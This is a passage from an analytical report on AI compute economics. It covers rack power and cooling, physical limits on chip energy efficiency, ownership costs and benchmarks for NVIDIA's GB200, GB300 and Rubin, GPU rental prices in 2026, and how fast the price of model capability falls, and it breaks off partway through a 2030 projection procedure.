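The cooling parts inside a rack are cheap compared with the GPUs. Wing VC cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that these parts cost about $49,860 for a GB300 rack, less than 1% of the rack's reported price of $6 million to $6.5 million. Pumps, pipes and outdoor coolers cost extra. Rubin can use coolant as warm as 45 °C, so many sites can release the heat to outside air without running chillers. NVIDIA says a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the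 year.

Dense racks also need thicker cables or a higher voltage. For a given amount of power, doubling the voltage halves the current. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the loss in the same wire falls by three-quarters. NVIDIA wants data centres to replace their usual 415- or 480-volt alternating current with 800-volt direct current, which it says saves energy and materials. Chips run on direct current, so the change also removes some conversion steps.

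Introl repeats a claim that the new system is up to 5% more efficient end to end, which would free enough power at a 100-megawatt site for about 2,000 more GPUs. The gain is small and happens only once, so the stronger reason to switch is that very dense racks would otherwise need too much copper.

Older buildings are harder to adapt. A hall with enough power for 100 racks at 125 kilowatts each can support only 55 racks at 227 kilowatts each. If power is the limit, the owner loses no computing capacity, because the new racks do more work per watt. But the owner has to pay for new cooling and wiring, and may have to leave floor space empty.

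### How far efficiency can rise

For decades, smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, so chips gained transistors without using much more power. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* argues that this pattern, called Dennard scaling, has broken down and that power could now cap American computing. But the end of Dennard scaling does not mean that chips are close to a physical limit.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated where that limit lies for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all digital chips. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

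energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches per operation, each of which charges one wire. The capacitance c is the charge a metre of wire holds per volt, L is the average length of a wire, and V is the supply voltage. The paper gives a range for each value at the limit, assuming 4-bit operations.

| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
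|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, joules | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, farads per metre | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Wire length, nanometres | 12.5 | 190 |
| Supply voltage, volts | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Thermodynamics limits how little energy each switch can use. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, and a transistor needs ten to a hundred times as much to work reliably. The minimum number of switches is that of a bare 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors, roughly a tenth of which switch in each operation.

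If every value is at the geometric midpoint of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, so a chip would perform about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. The paper's central estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10^15, because Ho and colleagues let the values vary, and the larger of the two energy terms dominates the total. Their estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction.

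They calculated that this leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100. To compare the H100's 16-bit performance with a 4-bit limit, they assumed that an operation with a quarter as many bits needs a sixteenth of the energy. Real chips have gained less efficiency than that from narrower formats. Rubin does 15 trillion FP4 operations per joule at maximum power, which leaves room for a 310-fold gain. Applying the same assumption to Rubin's BF16 performance gives about 170-fold.

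A 310-fold gain in efficiency would take about 25 years if efficiency doubled every three years, or about 14 years if it grew 52% a year. If the true limit were five times lower, reaching it would still take about 18 years at the slower rate or 10 years at the faster one.

The limit doesn't determine how quickly chips will approach it. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, the voltage falls from about 0.7 volts today to 0.6, and wire capacitance stays the same. The paper assumes that wires shrink in proportion to the gate spacing, so the energy needed to charge each one would fall only 1.7-fold. The savings TSMC promises for its processes up to A16 would reach about that level much sooner, so the roadmap may be too cautious. Even so, most of a 300-fold gain would have to come from designs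 that need fewer switches per operation, which usually means more specialised chips.

The estimated limit leaves out a more immediate obstacle, the energy needed to move data to and from memory. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules and that reading one bit from memory uses about 5 picojoules. Reading one 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 530 operations. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading Rubin's HBM at its full 19.2 terabytes per second would take about 770 watts, a third of the GPU's maximum power. HBM4 probably needs less energy per bit than that older figure, but a chip that keeps reading new data will remain far less efficient than one that reuses data it has already read.

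The estimate also excludes chips that recover the energy stored in their transistors, compute with light or do arithmetic inside the memory. These designs could exceed the limit for ordinary chips, but a forecast to 2030 does not need to include them, because even the pessimistic version of that limit is about a decade away.

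## Working out the cost of deployed compute

Once a GPU has power, links and a building, it costs its owner money every hour, whether or not it is working. Compute per deployed dollar sets the useful work it does against that cost:

compute per deployed dollar = P × u × a / C

P is the peak number of operations per hour, u is the share of that peak the software achieves, a is the share of time the GPU is running, and C is the total cost of ownership (TCO) per GPU-hour. Most of C pays for hardware bought at the start, which the owner has to recover over its useful life. Ignoring staff and repairs:

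C = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L) / 8,760 + building + electricity

K is the purchase price of the GPU plus its share of the server and network, r is the annual cost of capital, L is the useful life in years, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The table gives a recent value for each term.

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | About $42,000 for GB300 | Implied by Epoch AI's price-performance scores |
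| Chip, server and rack | $83,000–$90,000 for GB300 | Reported rack price divided by 72 |
| Network between racks | About 15% of system cost | Assumption |
| Building | $0.61 an hour for Rubin | Average rent for large blocks of space |
| Electricity | $0.20 an hour for Rubin | 2.5 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Cost of capital | 10% a year | Assumption |
| Useful life | 4–6 years | Assumption |
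| Share of time running | About 86% | NVIDIA's example site, where failures and restarts waste 10 of the 70 megawatts that reach the chips |
| Share of peak | 20–70% in training | Epoch AI's 2023 estimate |

In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues estimated the total cost of ownership (TCO) at $1.84 per GPU-hour for GB200, $2.36 for GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. These figures are for a company that owns its hardware. Subtracting $0.81 for Rubin's building and electricity leaves $2.76 for hardware, or 77% of the total. At 10% a year over five years, this amount would pay for about $92,000 of hardware per GPU, or $6.6 million per rack.

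The result depends heavily on the two financial assumptions. With the same $92,000 of hardware, Rubin's hourly cost would be:

| Cost of capital | 4-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.11 | $3.57 | $3.21 |
| 15% | $4.47 | $3.93 | $3.57 |

The second row may be closer to what some owners need. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, cloud companies that rent large clusters to AI laboratories for four or five years usually lock in annual returns in the teens.

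Late buyers may also pay more than these estimates assume. If a GB300 rack costs the reported $6 million to $6.5 million, and its building and electricity add about $0.60 per GPU-hour, the total is $3.10 to $3.30 per GPU-hour, about 30% to 40% more than $2.36. Large buyers may get discounts, but SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices in early 2026 by much more than their component costs rose.

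### What an hour of Rubin buys

Rubin costs 1.94 times as much per hour as GB200 and 1.51 times as much as GB300. Dividing Rubin's gain in each specification over either system by the corresponding ratio gives the gain per dollar.

| Peak specification per dollar of TCO | GB300 / GB200 | Rubin / GB200 | Rubin / GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, dense | 1.17 | 1.80 | 1.54 |
| FP8, dense | 0.78 | 1.80 | 2.31 |
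| BF16 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.78 | 1.24 | 1.59 |
| Memory capacity | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

For training in FP4, Rubin provides 1.8 times as much peak throughput per dollar as GB200, but for training in BF16 it provides nearly a fifth less. Its memory bandwidth per dollar would have been about 1.4 times that of GB200 if it had reached the 22 terabytes per second that NVIDIA announced in January 2026.

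### The first measurements of Rubin

CoreWeave's tenfold gain per megawatt was the first published measurement of Rubin's performance. The company ran DeepSeek-R1, a model few developers still use, on a pre-production Dell rack with no network to other racks. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. SemiAnalysis had not verified the results when it compared them with its own data from InferenceX, an open benchmark of inference hardware.

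The size of Rubin's advantage depends on the software running on the older chip and on how fast each user receives tokens. The table shows the ratios Ibarra and colleagues found.

| Rubin's advantage | Up to about 100 tokens per second per user | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per megawatt, GB200 with 2025 software | Under 3× at low speeds | About 10× | About 6× | GB200 can't run |
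| Output per megawatt, GB300 with July 2026 software | About 2× | – | About 4× | 5.4× |
| Cost per token, GB200 with 2025 software | Over 2× lower at low speeds | Nearly 8× lower | 5× lower | GB200 can't run |
| Cost per token, GB200 with July 2026 software | About 1.5× lower | – | 3× lower | GB200 can't run |

CoreWeave compared Rubin with GB200 results from 2025, when engineers were still learning to use that chip. Software can greatly improve a chip's performance after those early results. NVIDIA reports that on one DeepSeek-R1 test, its partner Nebius got 2.7 times as many tokens per second from GB300 as the chip's first entries had six months earlier. A comparison with the older result would attribute to the new chip gains that owners of the old one can get for free.

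Speed matters because giving each user faster answers means serving fewer users at a time, so the GPU spends more of its time reading weights and waiting for other GPUs. Blackwell's output then falls quickly, while Rubin has more bandwidth and exchanges data between GPUs with less delay. At 300 tokens per second, GB300 can barely run the model, which inflates the ratio.

Rubin's advantage over GB200 is smaller per dollar than per megawatt because its cost has risen more than its power use. Each Rubin GPU costs 1.94 times as much as GB200, so a tenfold gain per megawatt and an eightfold gain per dollar imply that it needs about 1.55 times as much power (8 × 1.94 / 10).

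These results could understate Rubin's performance. Larger models and longer tasks would make more use of its memory, and CoreWeave calls its measurement a starting point. But Rubin's results may improve less than Blackwell's did, because Rubin can run software that engineers have already tuned for Blackwell.

### Benchmark results since July

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, provides a more independent check. Companies test their own systems but must follow common rules on accuracy and response time. The September round included Rubin for the first time, as a preview entry. The ratios below are the results listed in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, divided by the number of GPUs and then by SemiAnalysis's TCO estimates.

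| Test | Rubin / GB300, per GPU | Rubin / GB300, per dollar | Rubin / GB200, per GPU | Rubin / GB200, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no time limit | 1.75 | 1.16 | 2.26 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1, standard speed | 2.32 | 1.53 | 2.94 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 2.51 | 1.66 | 2.72 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-VL, no time limit | 1.83 | 1.21 | 2.31 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-VL, standard speed | 1.92 | 1.27 | 2.59 | 1.34 |
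| Qwen3-VL, interactive | 3.74 | 2.48 | 7.29 | 3.76 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the standard test allows 80 milliseconds per token (12.5 tokens per second), and the interactive test allows 15 milliseconds (about 67 tokens per second). At both speeds, Rubin delivers 1.4 to 1.5 times the performance per dollar of GB200, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5. The largest ratio in the table, for Qwen3-VL, is less reliable because the GB200 entry used only 16 GPUs.

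NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises a gain of up to 3.7-fold over GB300, which matches the result of the interactive Qwen3-VL test. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports NVIDIA's range as 2.5- to 3.7-fold, which excludes the four lower results.

Training results followed in November. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports NVIDIA's claim that Rubin trained models up to twice as fast per GPU as GB300. After allowing for Rubin's higher cost, that is at most 1.3 times as much training per dollar. Software made a comparable difference in the same round, speeding up training on existing NVIDIA hardware by 20% to 85%, depending on the model, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

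NVIDIA claims much larger gains for AI agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's newer benchmark, which replays recorded coding sessions where a model works through many steps and its input keeps growing. NVIDIA ran the benchmark on Rubin and reported up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

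NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* also claims that each token costs up to 35 times less. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's cost estimates, which turn a 5.4-fold gain per megawatt over GB300 into a fivefold gain per dollar. At that rate, a 30-fold gain per megawatt would be about a 28-fold gain per dollar. The two claims may refer to different speeds or use different costs. Either way, a ratio this large probably means that GB300 was close to its limit, so it is a poor guide to the gain for cheaper, slower service.

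Until someone confirms the larger figures, a reasonable estimate is that Rubin delivers 1.5 times as much compute per deployed dollar as GB200. That is a gain of about 20% a year over the two and a quarter years between the chips, compared with about 30% a year for peak FP4 throughput per dollar.

### Rental prices in 2026

Developers who rent GPUs pay the market price, which can rise even if the owner's costs stay the same. Prices rose sharply in 2026:

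| Hardware and terms | Earlier price per GPU-hour | Later price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| B200, spot market | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) | +114% |
| Chips from 2024 onwards, posted on-demand price | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | +157% |
| Chips from 2020–2023, posted on-demand price | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | +19% |
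| Older chips, posted on-demand price | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% |

The H100 contract prices come from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. The B200 prices come from a market index quoted by the investor Tunguz. The other rows are medians from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* and partly reflect changes in which chips and providers were listed each month.

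The increase in H100 rents reduced compute per dollar by 28% in five months for anyone signing a new one-year contract (1 − 1.70 / 2.35). At a growth rate of 40% a year, it would have risen by 15% over the same period. A company that already owned its H100s saw no change, and a series based on purchase prices would not show the loss.

Renters also paid far more than it cost to provide the hardware. In late April, B200 rents were 2.7 times what SemiAnalysis later estimated it costs to own and run a GB200, which contains similar chips. The owners of scarce capacity keep that margin. SemiAnalysis reported that by March customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

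Prices also vary widely between sellers at any one time. According to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices*, Amazon charged $6.88 an hour for an on-demand H100 in October, and list prices were rising at several providers. Forecasters who use rental prices should track one type of contract, because switching from one-year to on-demand prices could look like a threefold increase.

### When to retire older chips

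SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, with some contracts running to 2028. The H100 came out in 2022, so a six-year life now looks realistic. Before the shortage, many analysts expected H100 rents to collapse as Blackwell arrived, and financial analysts criticised companies that spread the cost of their GPUs over six years.

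An owner has already paid for an old chip, so it is worth running as long as it rents for more than it costs to run. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts in total, twice the chip's own maximum, the building and electricity cost about $0.50 an hour. At a rent of $2.35 an hour, the owner keeps about $1.85.

The decision is harder when a site has no spare power, because one Rubin GPU at 2.5 kilowatts would replace about 1.8 H100s. The owner would give up $4.20 an hour in rent and spend $2.76 an hour on new hardware, so the Rubin GPU would have to earn about $7 an hour to break even. If H100 rents fell to $1 an hour, the break-even figure would fall to about $4.55. High rents therefore encourage owners to keep old chips, even at sites where new ones would do far more work with the same electricity.

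How well an old chip competes also depends on the job. On the coding benchmark, Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 gave about as much performance per dollar as the B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro when serving few sessions at once, but the H200 fell behind when serving many because it ran out of memory. On another model, the newer B300 gave 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. So old chips can do useful work for years, but their peak specifications may overstate what they can do on current models.

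A longer life makes each hour of computing cheaper, as the earlier table shows. Using Rubin for six years instead of five cuts its hourly cost by 10%. But part of that saving depends on the shortage. If computing became plentiful and rents fell, owners would retire chips earlier and have fewer hours over which to recover the purchase price.

### The cost of waiting for power

Suppose a Rubin GPU has a five-year life from the date of purchase but waits six months for electricity. It works for only 4.5 years, and the owner pays for capital while it sits idle. At 10% a year, the hardware cost of each working hour rises by:

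(1 − 1.1^−5) / (1.1^−0.5 − 1.1^−5) − 1 ≈ 14%

Hardware then costs about $3.15 per working hour instead of $2.76, which raises the total from $3.57 to about $3.96. Compute per dollar falls by about 10%. This assumes the owner pays no rent or electricity during the wait.

If the chip can run for a full five years after it is switched on, the only extra cost is six months of capital. This raises the hardware cost by 5% and lowers compute per dollar by about 4%. The larger figure is safer for forecasting because newer chips keep arriving while the old one sits unused.

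An industry-wide average should apply the loss from waiting only to the chips that wait. If a quarter of new chips were idle for six months, average compute per dollar would fall by about 2.5%. Epoch AI's price-performance series would not include this loss, because it counts chips when they are sold.

### What lower margins could give back

Computing could also get cheaper without better chips if sellers cut their prices. Components make up only about a third of what buyers pay for chips, so a much lower price would still cover the cost of parts. If NVIDIA halved the GB300's price from $42,000 to $21,000, the hourly cost would fall by $0.63, to $1.73. Compute per deployed dollar would rise by 37%, nearly as much as in a year of 40% growth. This gain could happen only once, though, and would leave NVIDIA with less money for research and software.

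Google and Amazon already avoid most of NVIDIA's margin by designing their own chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up about 5% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked but about 11% of the peak performance bought.

The TPU v6e's 2.5-fold lead in price-performance shrinks once other costs are included. Matching one $42,000 GB300 would take about $16,800 of TPUs. If everything else cost the same, the hourly total would fall from $2.36 to about $1.60, and compute per dollar would be 1.5 times as high. Smaller chips need more servers and links for the same performance, so the real advantage is probably lower.

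In-house chips can handle large training runs. In November's MLPerf round, Google trained a model on 8,192 of its newest TPUs and reported 96% efficiency when scaling up to 4,096. But a developer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, and while customers compete for every available accelerator, Google has little reason to charge much less than the going rate. TPUs also draw on the same scarce supply of packaging and memory as other accelerators.

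AMD puts more direct pressure on NVIDIA's prices, at least for some work. Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X beat the GB300 on performance per dollar over part of the range they tested with Kimi K3. It also matched the B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro until new software put NVIDIA ahead in August. For fast responses from GLM 5.3, NVIDIA's lead was so large that its tokens would have been cheaper even if AMD had given its chips away. A rival therefore needs competitive software as well as a low price to force NVIDIA to respond.

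NVIDIA is unlikely to face much pressure to cut prices while buyers want more accelerators than the industry can make. New memory factories should add substantial output in 2028, so a forecast should not assume a large fall in margins before then. From 2028, it could allow for a one-time gain of up to about 40% in compute per deployed dollar, but the central case should include only part of that gain.

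## Converting compute per dollar into capability per dollar

Compute per deployed dollar measures how much arithmetic a budget buys, but buyers want capability. "Capability per dollar" can mean either the price of a fixed level of performance, such as answering science questions with 80% accuracy, or the level of performance that a fixed budget buys.

The two move at different rates because extra computing has diminishing returns. On many tests, each tenfold increase in computing raises performance by a roughly constant amount:

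performance = c + k × log₁₀(budget × efficiency)

Here efficiency is the effective compute each dollar buys, and c and k are constants for the test. If efficiency rises tenfold every year, the price of today's performance falls to a tenth after one year, a hundredth after two and a thousandth after three. If a buyer keeps spending the same amount, performance rises by only k, 2k and 3k over the same periods.

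### Why the price of a capability falls

The price of a fixed level of performance falls for three reasons, which multiply:

annual price fall = h × a × m

The hardware term, h, is the growth in compute per dollar. The algorithmic term, a, is the factor by which better models and software reduce the compute needed for the same result. It includes faster software on a given chip and, if the forecaster measures hardware by TPP, the speedup from switching to a narrower number format. The margin term, m, is above 1 when sellers' margins shrink and below 1 when they grow.

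Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated all three. They combined Epoch AI's benchmark results with archived prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks what they cost, for April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. This matters because newer reasoning models often cost less per token but write many more tokens. They then fitted:

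log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main sample leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold a year on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimated fall on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was 4.7-fold a year, but this is based on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

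To isolate the effect of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis for open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then removed hardware progress by multiplying the factor by which prices fell each year by 0.7, assuming that the cost of a fixed amount of computing drops 30% a year. Dividing the factor for all models by the factor for open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the effect of changing profit margins.

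| Annual factor | Total | Hardware | Algorithms and software | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in their hardware adjustment by treating costs as falling 30% a year. Their source, Rahman, found that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which means costs fall 23%. Correcting this raises the algorithmic term to about 3.5 or 3.6. Using Epoch AI's 49% growth rate instead would lower it to 3.1.

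The estimate depends much more on which models are included. With every open-weight model included, costs on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from hardware improvements alone. Even in the main sample, the 90% interval for the algorithmic term on that test runs from 1.5 to 6.8. A threefold gain is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but with wide error bars.

Sellers can't keep lowering prices for long by cutting their margins. A seller whose margin is half the price can halve the price only once before reaching cost. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen token prices within six weeks. Outsiders can't tell how much of such a cut comes from lower costs rather than lower margins.

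### Why price studies disagree

Published estimates of how fast prices fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The highest come from an early Epoch AI study, which tracked the price per token of reaching set scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. Price per token also doesn't account for growth in the number of tokens per answer.

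In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate that does count tokens. In that estimate, the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes the method, which tracks the cheapest model that reaches each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions for about $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.0004 a question.

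Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a new level of capability. According to Pplware, they fall by an average of 66% a quarter at first, or about 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or less than fivefold a year. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. One possible explanation, from the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that a new capability carries a scarcity premium until competitors catch up. Epoch did not test this explanation, but whatever the cause, extending the early rate over several years will overstate the fall.

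*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used the methods of official price statistics and got a much lower figure. Zhu placed models on one capability scale built from 64 benchmarks, then estimated how the posted price of a token changed each month at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
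|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early study | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a score | To early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Answering a question with the cheapest model that reaches a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens from all models on sale, at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

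Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, even models that few people use. In a subset of 56 models from 2025, weighting by use raised the annual price fall from 7-fold to 22-fold. But equal weighting is only part of the explanation. When Zhu tracked just the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, its price fell only 1.6-fold a year, close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest band. Capabilities that were already common seem to get cheaper slowly.

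Zhu's index also fell in steps as new models appeared. It stopped falling between January and July 2026, although the interval is too wide to be sure that prices did. GPU rents rose sharply in the first months of that period, which may have contributed.

The first version of the paper also reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. That result came from estimating prices over seven-month windows. With 13-month windows, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. The task data cover only 17 months, so the longer windows leave very few months to compare. Zhu also had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and applied it to the model's whole life. He withdrew the result in a revision, where every interval for the price per task includes zero.

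Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, groups models by market tier and finds that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These rates are close to Zhu's, but they describe prices within a tier rather than at a fixed level of performance.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely, from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and measure different things. The 3-fold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is for the computing needed to run a model at a given score. Epoch AI's estimate of about 6-fold, from its work on combining benchmarks into one scale, is for the computing needed to train a model to a given capability.

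The highest figures, 16- to 60-fold, measure how quickly developers reduce the training compute needed to match an earlier leading model. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, so these figures probably overstate how fast the leaders improve.

Only the threefold estimate belongs in the price formula. Cheaper training doesn't necessarily make a model cheaper to run, and multiplying the two rates would count some improvements twice.

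Over four years, the hardware and algorithmic terms compound as follows:

- Hardware at 20% a year: 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1
- Hardware at 49% a year: 1.49⁴ ≈ 4.9
- Algorithms at threefold a year: 3⁴ = 81

If margins stay constant, the price of a fixed capability would fall about 170-fold at the lower hardware rate and 400-fold at the higher one. Algorithmic progress contributes 6.3 doublings, and hardware contributes between 1 and 2.3. Raising the algorithmic rate from 3 to 3.7 would reduce the price as much as moving from the lower hardware rate to the higher one. At these rates, the packaging, memory and power constraints have little effect on the price of a capability.

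### Whether algorithms depend on hardware

That conclusion assumes algorithms would improve just as fast with less compute. Researchers need accelerators to test ideas, and some ideas improve results only in large models. If slower hardware progress also slows progress in algorithms, it reduces capability per dollar by more than the comparison suggests.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and other colleagues, supports part of this concern. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group could explain less than a 100-fold gain with the innovations they tested at small scale or found in the literature. Most of the gain they could account for came from replacing an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing,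 so developers with less computing would have gained much less from the switch.

It is less clear whether more researchers could make up for scarce computing. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this in 2025 using data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, researchers and computing were good substitutes. In another, which accounted for experiments getting larger as leading models grow, extra researchers could not replace computing at all. Four companies are too few to determine which version is right.

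In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that the rising cost of running models could make each round of training and testing slower and more expensive. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, requires developers to run the model many times, and the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year.

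A simple formula shows how much the dependence could matter:

ln a = ln 3 × (1 − d + d × q)

Here d is the share of algorithmic progress that depends on growing research compute, and q is the growth rate of research compute divided by its recent growth rate, with both rates in logarithms. If research spending grows 1.7-fold a year, roughly as fast as chip spending, research compute grows 2.5-fold a year when hardware improves by 49% a year, but only 2.0-fold when it improves by 20%. In the slower case, q is about 0.77.

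| Share of algorithmic progress that depends on compute | Four-year algorithmic gain, hardware at 20% | Total gain, hardware at 20% | Total gain, hardware at 49% | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 168 | 399 | 2.4 |
| Half | 49 | 101 | 399 | 4.0 |
| All | 29 | 60 | 399 | 6.6 |

If all algorithmic progress depends on compute, slower hardware progress reduces the four-year gain by a factor of 6.6 instead of 2.4. The share that actually depends on compute is unknown. The formula also assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as hardware progress does, but developers can keep applying existing ideas for some time after research slows.

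Companies can offset slower hardware progress by spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those budgets also pay for serving customers, so they don't show how fast research compute is growing. Spending can't keep growing at that pace indefinitely. Once it slows, better hardware will have to supply more of the growth in research compute.

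Automated research would still need accelerators, because AI agents run on them too. According to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. A shortage of accelerators could therefore limit both experiments and some of the work of designing them.

### What a fixed budget buys

Gundlach and colleagues measured progress at a fixed budget by comparing how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for cost. On GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose 1.30 a year for the best-value models but 0.68 at constant cost, so about half of the progress came with higher spending. The adjustment reduced the rate by only 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning may explain the smaller reductions, since it can improve mathematics and coding without directly making a model more expensive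 to run.

The same data show that returns can diminish sharply. At any given date, a model that cost ten times as much to run on GPQA Diamond scored about 0.57 logits higher. (This assumes the paper uses base-10 logarithms, which it does not state, but base 10 reproduces its price results.) Starting from 50%, four tenfold increases in cost would raise the score to 64%, 76%, 85% and 91%.

If hardware improves by 20% a year, four years of hardware progress alone would raise that 50% to about 54%. At 49% a year, it would raise it to 60%. The gain from extra computing varies by test, however, and on AIME a tenfold increase in cost would raise a score from 50% to 82%. These comparisons can't prove that the extra spending caused the higher scores, because expensive models differ from cheap ones in other ways.

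A fixed budget may not be the right standard if models are taking on larger jobs. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that leading models complete tasks of this length for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. At 3%, if a person costs $100 an hour, a model would cost $30 for a ten-hour task and $60 for a 20-hour task. A test with a fixed $30 budget would miss some of the progress to longer tasks, even though the model's cost is the same share of the human cost.

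Capability indices, such as Zhu's scale and the Epoch Capabilities Index, combine many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models tested on different ones. Zhu found that the average capability of models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in 18 months, while their average price per token rose only slightly. This is strong evidence that a given price per token now buys a better model, but it does not show how much more a fixed budget can accomplish, because the better model may use more tokens per task.

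Dividing an index score by a price is not meaningful because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The distances between models are also uncertain. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated annual price decline went from 40% to 29%. An index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much capability a dollar buys. A forecast should instead name a test and give either the expected score for a given budget or the cost of reaching a given score.

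## Building and testing a projection to 2030

Any forecast of capability per dollar needs a growth rate for hardware. The evidence on memory, packaging, links and power overlaps, so a forecaster has to combine it in an order that counts each effect once.

### The procedure

1. Choose a base rate for price-performance. The historical range is 30% to 49% a year, with 40% as a sensible single figure. Over four years, 40% a year gives a 3.8-fold gain.
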